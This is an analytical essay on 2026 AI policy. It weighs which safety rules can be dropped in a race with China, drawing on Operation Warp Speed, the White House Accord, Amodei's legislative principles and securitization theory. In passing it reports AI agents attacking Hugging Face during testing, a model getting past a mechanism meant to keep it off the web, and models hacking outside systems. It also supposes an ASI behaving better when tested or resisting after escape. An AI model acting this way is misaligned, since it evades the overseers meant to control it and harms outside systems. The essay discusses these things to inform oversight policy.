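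Whether a rule can be dropped safely depends on its effects, not its purpose. A law with "safety" in its title might produce only paperwork, while a company's efforts to protect its trade secrets might also stop a foreign government from stealing a dangerous model.

The question about speed is whether the delay a rule causes meets the necessity condition. A rule can prevent disasters and still cause more delay than necessary. The government should then replace it with a faster rule that protects people equally well.

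Accidental delays, such as when an official loses a planning application, are a poor safeguard against the dangers of AI. Critics of racing could object that if researchers need more time to learn how to control AI, any delay lowers the risk, so no rule can be dropped without adding to the danger. But accidental delays come at random rather than when systems are most dangerous, and they hold up the computers that safety researchers need. They also slow only the home country, which uses up any lead it has, and may drive companies to build in countries with weaker security. A deliberate slowdown would gain the same time with fewer of these drawbacks.

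### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop, make and distribute vaccines against Covid-19. A new vaccine commonly takes about ten years, and the previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. The government authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

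A company normally tests a vaccine in three phases and studies the results of each before paying for the next. It waits to manufacture at scale until it expects approval, because most vaccines fail. Under Warp Speed, companies overlapped the phases, and the government paid for doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless. The government backed six vaccines, expecting some to fail, and promised up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, whose vaccine the United States never authorised.

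But the programme kept the large trials. Moderna gave its vaccine or a placebo to about 30,000 volunteers, and Pfizer did the same with about 44,000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases, and wanted half the volunteers observed for at least two months after their last dose. The observation requirement effectively ruled out a vaccine before the November election. The White House delayed it, but the FDA published it in October. When a volunteer in AstraZeneca's trial became seriously ill, the American part of the trial stopped for more than six weeks.

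These choices were sensible by this test. Waiting to manufacture a vaccine guards against wasting money, so a government willing to lose the money can stop waiting without endangering patients. Trials guard against a vaccine that is harmful or useless. Some people proposed trials in which researchers would deliberately infect volunteers. These might have shown sooner whether a vaccine worked, but they would have revealed less about side effects because they would have involved far fewer people, most of them young and healthy.

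The safeguards still took time. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and regulators authorised it 32 days later, while more than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19. The trials also didn't catch everything. In April 2021 officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly 7 million doses. A trial of about 44,000 people had been too small to establish such a rare risk.

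Warp Speed shows that an emergency programme can save years without giving up its main safeguard. Other programmes may not be able to do the same, because the vaccine developers had unusual advantages, including years of research on related viruses and a disease so widespread that the trials produced clear results within months.

The comparison with AI is weak in other ways too. Officials could stop using a vaccine that turned out to be dangerous, whereas an escaped ASI might resist them. Researchers could measure a vaccine's effects by comparing two groups of people, but nobody can release an ASI into some worlds and not others. An ASI might also detect that it is being tested and behave better, which a vaccine can't do. The FDA had the legal power to refuse a vaccine and decades of experience in judging them, and no agency has either for ASI. The comparison still gives us a reason to look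 for delays that exist only to save money, or because people do things in sequence that they could do at the same time.

### Applying the test to AI policy

The table gives provisional answers for seven rules and policies in the American debate.

| Rule or policy | Failure the rules guard against | Would removal raise the chance of catastrophe? | Could the same protection come faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
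| Permits for data centres and power supply | Pollution, damage to land, strain on the grid | Not directly | Yes, if agencies review plans at the same time |
| Rules that the AI Action Plan attacks | Many, from local nuisance to unsafe AI | For some rules | Depends on the rule |
| State AI laws | Hidden dangers in advanced models; fraud, bias and harm to children | For laws on advanced models, probably | Yes, through an equally strong federal law |
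| Pre-release testing | Public release of a dangerous model | Yes | Partly, by testing during training |
| Security for model weights | Theft or escape of a model | Yes | Partly, by using AI to find flaws |
| Outside auditors | A company misjudging or hiding a danger | Probably | Yes, by placing them inside the company |
| Limits on AI-run AI research | Progress too fast to control; a misaligned model shaping its successor | Probably, but nobody knows by how much | Nobody knows |

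Permits are the clearest case of red tape. In a July 2025 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, Trump promised to ease federal regulation of large data centres and the power lines that serve them, and to offer federal land for building. Opening a data centre a year early does not make the AI inside it any harder to control. The exception is security, because builders in a hurry might leave out anti-spying protections that would be hard to add later.

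Much of the AI Action Plan, published the same month, concerns permits and electricity, but it also calls for research on controlling AI and for government testing of advanced models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House believed at the time that a hands-off policy towards commercial AI would best ensure victory over China. By the test, the plan's weakness is that it treats "onerous regulation" as one category. It proposes to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, even though a burdensome rule can prevent a disaster.

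The Trump administration has changed its mind about one safeguard. In January 2025 Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI. PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the reversal 17 months later. The new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified tests of AI models. Two months before the order, Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners, and its ability to find thousands of unknown software flaws alarmed governments and banks. The old review may have been useful all along, or it may have become useful as models improved. If it became useful later, governments need to reassess which rules they can drop without adding to the danger as the technology changes.

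State laws need to be judged one by one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names three that his company supported, in California, New York and Illinois. They require developers of advanced models to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Other state rules cover subjects such as faked videos, and Mowshowitz would let Congress override some of those while leaving states free to regulate the most advanced models.

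One federal law could give the same protection as fifty different state laws with less work for companies, but abolishing the state laws before Congress replaces them would leave neither in force. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules without putting federal rules in their place, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The White House (2026) has since set out a national policy framework, which was still a proposal in July.

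Pre-release testing easily meets this standard, though its usual form has a gap. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule that applied only on the day of release would have come too late. Testing during training could find problems sooner and save time at the end, much as Warp Speed saved time by overlapping its trials.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Even someone who cares only about winning should want to protect the weights, since a theft could wipe out a country's lead. AI can speed up this work. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many of which its models found.

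### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord says that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
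2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These commitments could lower the risk of losing control, but the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

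The one real advantage of a voluntary accord is speed. The companies signed this one 17 days after Amodei's first appeal for a slowdown, whereas Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after the appeal. It is less clear how much protection the accord adds. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that the model behind the Hugging Face attack got past a mechanism OpenAI had built to keep it off the web.

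According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal checks are of little use if executives can ignore the results. A board committee might make the results harder to ignore, but its members also answer to the company's owners.

### Amodei's five principles

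Amodei thinks the rules need legal force. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises his November outline of legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, not just when they released it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test the models. They could block a release or stop training.
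3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as in the first step of his pacing plan.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The first two principles would close the gap left by testing only public releases. In June Amodei had proposed a narrower system, based on aviation, in which regulators would test models before release for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. He still rejects a general halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

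*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei considers two methods for the fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block new models until their safeguards are good enough. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. This method also does better on the question about speed, because a company that solved its safety problems quickly could move on quickly.

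The waiting period is the most unusual proposal. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei has in mind 60 to 90 days. The time a company would lose depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. Suppose it would make research 1.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model would do what they could have done in 60 days with the new one, so they would lose 30 days. The table extends the calculation.

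| How much faster research would be with the new model | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days |

The wait therefore holds back progress only slightly when a new model adds little, but much more when the model would greatly speed up research, which is also when the danger of runaway progress is greatest. That is a good feature in a safety rule, but a country only a few months ahead would give up much of its lead by losing a month or two each time, unless its rival slowed down too.

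Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called this an experiment that might get longer. The company has also delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks to better protect the weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The difference between 14 days and 90 fits his view that one company cannot go far alone. He writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

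### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan an obvious case of regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote his complaint that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also says the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

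The economics behind this are sound. The $25 million that Scott Alexander allows for safety tests would hardly matter to a company that spends billions training a model, but it would take up a quarter of a start-up's $100 million budget. A rule that kept new companies out would leave fewer firms in control of a very powerful technology, which is a danger in itself.

Amodei can answer that his rules would exempt anyone who isn't near the frontier. This protects most start-ups, but one growing fast enough to threaten the leaders would face the costs of the rules just as it began to compete. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. The more small companies a law exempts, the less it can do about those models. Public money for testing might ease the problem, because small developers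 could then be required to test their models without having to pay for it.

Sacks also doubts his opponents' motives. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the September debate began with an "orchestrated" event, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Amodei does have a commercial interest, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei published his principles. But a rule that enriches a company can also prevent a disaster. The test is what the rule does, so showing who profits from it isn't enough to show that it's red tape.

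The risk of capture is a reason to examine who would write and enforce the rules. Under the accord that Sacks welcomed, leading companies meet to set the standards themselves. A public agency with its own experts might be harder to capture, and publishing its decisions would help outsiders notice if companies were shaping them.

### Is liability enough?

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's view that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies. People harmed by an AI product could sue its maker, and the fear of lawsuits would make companies careful. Officials would not have to predict which dangers mattered, and a careful start-up would not have to pay for tests it did not need. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggests that fears of harm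 from AI are overblown and "becoming a panic".

Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so if its model might do $10 trillion of damage, its owners have reason to ignore nine-tenths of the harm. And if an ASI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

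### Do the existing rules make anyone safer?

Some people doubt that current AI rules achieve much, and Amodei partly agrees about the early ones. He thinks strict laws in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, might well have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main dangers. He therefore favoured laws that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. A company can fully comply with such a law and still build something it cannot control.

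Dropping a rule that does nothing adds no danger. But dropping a disclosure rule may not save much time, since disclosure takes little work. Someone who wants to win a race has better rules to drop, such as those on permits for power lines. Disclosure can also prevent harm indirectly, by showing legislators which stronger rules they need.

Mowshowitz draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. If he is right, the main problem with today's rules is that they lack measures that would make people safer, and cutting red tape would not fix that.

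### When nobody knows what a rule does

Nobody can yet say whether dropping some rules, such as the waiting period, would add to the danger. The wait might give evaluators time to discover that a model is deceptive, or they might learn no more in 90 days than in 14. People then have to decide whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to keep the rule or those who want to drop it.

A defender of racing can argue that every delay in an emergency helps the rival, so anyone who wants a rule must prove that it works. A critic can instead require proof that dropping a rule is safe. Applied strictly, the defender's standard would remove any safeguard against a disaster that has not happened yet, and the critic's would keep all useless paperwork.

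It is better to compare the expected harm from dropping a rule with the expected harm from keeping it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rule is safety-critical, and that dropping a safety-critical rule adds five percentage points to the chance of losing control. Dropping the rule then adds one point on average. Suppose too that losing a 90-day lead would add 20 points to the chance of domination, and that losing part of the lead would add a proportionate amount. A rule that delays work by a week then adds about 1.6 points to the chance of domination, so it is worth keeping only if loss of control is more than 1.6 times as bad as domination. A rule that delays work by a day adds about 0.2 points, so it is worth keeping unless domination is more than 4.5 times as bad as loss of control.

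With these invented numbers, not knowing whether a rule works is a good reason to keep it if it causes little delay, but a weaker reason if the delay is long. The Cold War weapons programmes often skipped safeguards that would have caused little delay. When a rule would add months, its supporters should have to offer some evidence that it works, and the government should pay for research to find out whether it does.

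The burden of proof should also depend on who can get the evidence. An AI company knows far more than the public about how its models behave and which safeguards have stopped them, so it makes sense for the company to show that it can do without a safeguard. By the same principle, an agency that wants a long review of a power line would have to name the catastrophe the review prevents.

US drug law offers a precedent. A manufacturer normally has to give the FDA substantial evidence that a drug works. In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a drug if it is reasonable to believe that the drug may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The emergency lowers the standard of proof, but the manufacturer still has to meet it, and the FDA can still refuse.

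Suspending a doubtful rule for a year as an experiment would reveal little about its effect on rare disasters. If removing the rule raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 3 per cent, there would still be a 97 per cent chance of a year without one, and many people would conclude that the rule had been useless. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they give an earlier warning. A government that experiments with dropping rules should therefore keep the ones that make companies report their accidents.

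## Why do emergency arguments overlook dangers a country creates for itself?

A government can tell safeguards from red tape only if it looks for dangers at home as well as abroad. The officials who ran the Cold War weapons programmes often neglected dangers at home, even when these were well known and cheap to remedy. Some scholars of international relations attribute this kind of neglect to how people come to see an issue as an emergency.

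### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to the theory, somebody with authority tries to securitize an issue by declaring that it threatens the survival of something valuable and that ordinary politics cannot deal with it. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience agrees, and the audience will then tolerate measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or detention without trial.

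Under the theory, a threat can be real, but its size doesn't by itself decide whether people treat it as a matter of security. Balzacq and colleagues (2015) give the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. People can also fail to see a real danger as a security matter. In 1949, Hanford's own staff released 8,000 curies of iodine-131 over Washington state in the Green Run. Officials regarded it as an experiment, but Americans would have called it an attack if Soviet agents had done it.

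Each part of the process appears in the American debate about AI:

- **Who declares the threat.** In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that losing the American edge over China would be a "national security threat", according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. His office gives such a warning weight.
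- **What they want to protect.** Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He wanted to protect the United States and, beyond it, the free world.
- **Who has to accept the claim.** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission addressed its 2024 report to Congress, which controls the money and makes the laws.
- **What extraordinary measures follow.** The commissioners asked for a programme like the Manhattan Project.

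Congress did not immediately agree with the report. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of a race to ASI had not yet had much influence on American military and industrial policy. Most politicians still wanted a general lead in technology.

But blocking a safety rule takes much less agreement than launching a Manhattan Project, because legislators only have to do nothing. Johnson accepted that AI needed guardrails but said Congress would not lead in regulating AI safety. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that once the president's advisers treat American primacy as essential to national security, they can oppose any slowdown as dangerous.

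### Why the danger at home drops out of sight

One explanation is that an emergency argument is usually about an enemy. China has leaders, plans and an army, so it is easy to picture as a threat. An ASI that escaped from a Californian laboratory would have been built by the same scientists who, in that argument, are defending the country. By one critic's count, Aschenbrenner used the word "existential" seven times in *Situational Awareness*. Three referred to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity. This shows what he emphasised, but it doesn't show that he overlooked the danger, and he also made "We must not screw it up" one of his three main principles.

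People who raise doubts in an emergency can also look weak or disloyal. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which the charges against him included his opposition to the bomb. Other scientists could see that they might be punished for dissent too. Nobody has treated critics of the AI race so harshly, though Trump has likened people who warn about AI to "very negative forces".

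Secrecy prevents criticism more thoroughly, since people can't object to a risk they have never heard of. Eisenhower could not publish the photographs that cast doubt on the missile gap. Katzke and Futerman expect that a race to ASI would have to be fast and secret, and would therefore go ahead without public input.

Finally, some groups gain from the alarm. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often expand until they provoke a coalition against them. He argued that the benefits of expansion go to a few well-organised groups, such as armed forces and arms makers, while the burdens are spread over everyone else. These groups support each other's programmes and justify them all by exaggerating foreign threats. Before 1914, German industrialists wanted a large navy and German landowners wanted tariffs on grain, and they got both. The navy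 alarmed Britain, the tariffs angered Russia, and Germany ended up fighting the two together, a result nobody had chosen. Some leaders came to believe the stories their supporters had told to win votes.

The AI industry partly fits this pattern. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His company would profit from faster American innovation and might profit from slowing rivals, whereas everyone would share the harm from an uncontrolled ASI. But Snyder thought that democracies were less prone to such myths, because the people who bear the burden can vote and argue. The industry's interests also aren't all the same. Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals for slowing down would all benefit Anthropic.

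A simpler explanation for some of the neglect is that officials have considered the danger and think it is small. Trump says the disasters his critics describe will not happen. If he has good grounds for this, he has no blind spot. Dismissing a danger is a judgement rather than a blind spot if someone has checked, as Lord Cherwell did when he ordered a study of the bombers' photographs.

### Dangers to all humanity

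The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral thesis on a larger version of the problem. States spend enormous sums on their security but often do little about dangers that could destroy them all at once. Sears called this "macrosecuritization failure". It happens when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to remove the danger.

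Sears examined ten attempts to win such a response. They concerned the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, a ban on nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI. Campaigners had at least some success on proliferation, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the ozone hole. In the other six cases, the great powers never agreed that humanity faced a common threat that took priority over their rivalry.

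He thought that security in these cases can mean protecting humanity from a technology, which calls for mutual restraint, or protecting the nation from a rival, which calls for more of the technology. The national view tends to prevail when the balance of power is unstable, when powerful groups at home favour it, and when leaders fear each other more than they fear the common danger.

The attempt to control atomic energy illustrates this. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Both governments saw the danger of an arms race, but neither would act first and trust the other to follow.

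The successes are harder to interpret. Most countries gave up biological weapons by treaty in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept its programme, as the Sverdlovsk leak eventually revealed. The ozone agreement of 1987 has worked much better, but industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and no country's armed forces depended on them. States may have cooperated because they had little to lose, not because campaigners had described the danger in the right way. If so, ASI will be one of the hardest cases, since people expect it to bring great wealth and military power.

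In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find the existing explanations for these failures unconvincing and too specific to particular cases. They look instead at how people think about time, because calling something an existential threat to humanity suggests that humanity's time may run out. People may find that hard to believe of nuclear weapons, which most of them have lived with since birth, but nobody has had time to get used to ASI.

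### How the bomb became permanent

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall builds on Sears to examine why the world adopted nuclear weapons and then could not get rid of them, even though relying on them forever is likely to end in catastrophe.

Part of his answer is that people disagreed about the danger when it would have been easiest to act. Leading scientists called for international control of the bomb or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people understood the threat, governments had built armed forces and alliances around the bomb, and giving it up had become hard. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do.

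Rendall also thinks nuclear weapons are a tempting trade-off for each generation. They seem to make major wars less frequent but the worst war far more destructive. Suppose deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The risk is about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term, but about 63 per cent over a century. Each government gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the risk to its successors. Voters don't object much. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it as one of their country's biggest problems. It seemed remote, and they didn't think they could do anything about it.

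A race to ASI could tempt governments in the same way if it consisted of many small steps. Each new model might bring large profits and a slight risk of disaster, so one more step would always look worthwhile. The parallel is weaker if ASI is only a few years away, because today's leaders would then face most of the danger themselves. The parallel also depends on whether researchers can solve alignment once or will have to keep solving it, as Rendall suspects they might.

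### Two emergencies in 2026

Sears died before the summer of 2026, when some of the most powerful people in AI publicly described loss of control as a threat. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within two days it had more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

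The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

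This was a mild alarm. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some used stronger language in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, called an effort backed by the United States "existential" for the liberties of the free world and for everyone's prosperity.

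A warning from China followed on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The warning was evidently deliberate, since the journal's website repeated it 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of the essay.

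In *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay may express only the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers read the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The warning is also just one sentence in a long paragraph about faked recordings, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons.

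Qing's recommendations are ordinary. He wants laws, monitoring, emergency plans and red lines to keep AI always under human control. He does not ask anyone to slow down, and he suggests that countries build trust by starting with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Although he declares a threat to human survival himself, he accuses "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of stretching the idea of security too far in AI and using it to justify export controls.

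| | Emergency argument for racing | *Pacing the Frontier* | *Qiushi* essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat | Some officials, investors and analysts | Employees of AI companies | A Communist Party journal |
| Source of the danger | China | AI that advances faster than people can control it | AI, along with rivalry between countries |
| Whom they have to persuade | Congress, the president and voters | The American government | Chinese officials and other governments |
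| What they want done | A national programme or fewer rules | Tools for slowing down | Laws, monitoring and cooperation |

These documents show that some influential people do acknowledge the danger. The letter is especially hard to reconcile with the theory that interested groups hide the risks, since many of its signatories would grow richer if their companies raced ahead. Meta's chief scientist signed it less than two weeks before Zuckerberg published the remark about slowing rivals.

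But Sears was asking what states do, and so far they have done little. In September Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, 2026). He signed the White House Accord later that month, but it has no legal force. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though China's account of the meeting adds little detail. This is more than either government had offered a year earlier, but either would do much more if an enemy threatened to kill all its citizens.

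The debate in 2026 is better described as a conflict between two emergencies, losing the race and losing control of AI, than as simple neglect of the second. This conflict exists within individual people's views as well as between camps. Amodei signed the letter, yet he wants democracies to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead over China.

The two emergencies may also conflict less than they seem to. A president who doesn't care about humanity in general can still accept Katzke and Futerman's argument, because it appeals only to a state's own survival. Lewis-Jones (2025) makes a related point about nuclear weapons, that a state also undermines its own security when it ignores threats to civilisation. If they are right, people who fear loss of control need only persuade governments that one of the threats to the nation comes from within it, without asking them to put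 humanity ahead of the nation.

### Does the language of emergency drive decisions?

Securitization theory's main weakness is that it may explain speeches better than decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union might have failed to control atomic energy because each had good reason to distrust the other, whatever their leaders said. Talk of national danger would then be a result of their rivalry, not a cause of the failure. The theory is also hard to test because it can explain either outcome. If a government acts on a warning, a supporter of the theory can conclude that the warning was persuasive, and if the government does not act, that the national account was more persuasive.

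E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* argues that scholars should study what people do about a threat as well as how they describe it. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Anyone who listened only to Trump's speeches would not have expected such extraordinary measures against American companies. Still, export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreigners. The government was more willing to interrupt the companies' work over who might use a model than over whether anyone could control it.

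Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, also argues that scholars have wrongly treated the audience as passive, when audiences help decide what counts as a threat and what to do about it. For example, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had heard for years from executives and politicians that the race was a matter of national survival. They responded with their own warning, which several of the executives also signed.

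These criticisms weaken the theory as a general law, but they do not affect the objection to racing. That objection depends on whether racing adds to the danger, not on why officials might fail to notice. The theory helps explain how a government could make such a mistake without anyone intending it.

### Could a second emergency be abused?

If declaring an emergency over China can excuse bad policies, declaring one over losing control of AI could do the same. A government might use it to justify censoring research, spying on programmers, seizing a company's models or even attacking a foreign data centre. Buzan and his co-authors generally thought it better to return an issue to ordinary politics, where people can argue about it, than to treat it as an emergency.

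Sears had proposed that security policy should aim first at the survival of humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or "globalise power". Nobody has been elected to speak for humanity, so in practice powerful governments, companies or experts would do so.

The investor Peter Thiel goes much further, claiming that warnings of existential danger from AGI and climate change prepare the way for a global tyranny, according to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. His remedy includes military competition and state surveillance using AI. Thiel is right that a body with the power to stop AI development everywhere would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But he treats the threat of tyranny as another emergency, and the surveillance in his remedy could itself help a state become tyrannical.

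A more likely abuse is that a few already powerful people would gain control of AI. TechSpot reports that Trump thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a president with a "high IQ", which would leave the decision to one official. Leaving it to the companies is also risky. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, but Karpf predicts that they would earn far less than the engineers beside them and end up applying for the engineers' jobs. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could already do more to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

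People who want emergency powers over AI should therefore have to meet the same conditions as people who want to race. They should have to show that the powers would make loss of control less likely and that nothing less harmful would work as well. A law that required every large developer to pass the same published tests, and let courts review the results, would be easier to justify than a secret committee that could halt one company's work and spare another's. A time limit would also help, since the United States has often kept emergency measures long after the emergency ended.

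Someone who thinks ASI is only months away may reply that there is no time for courts and published tests. Advocates of racing say the same about safety rules.
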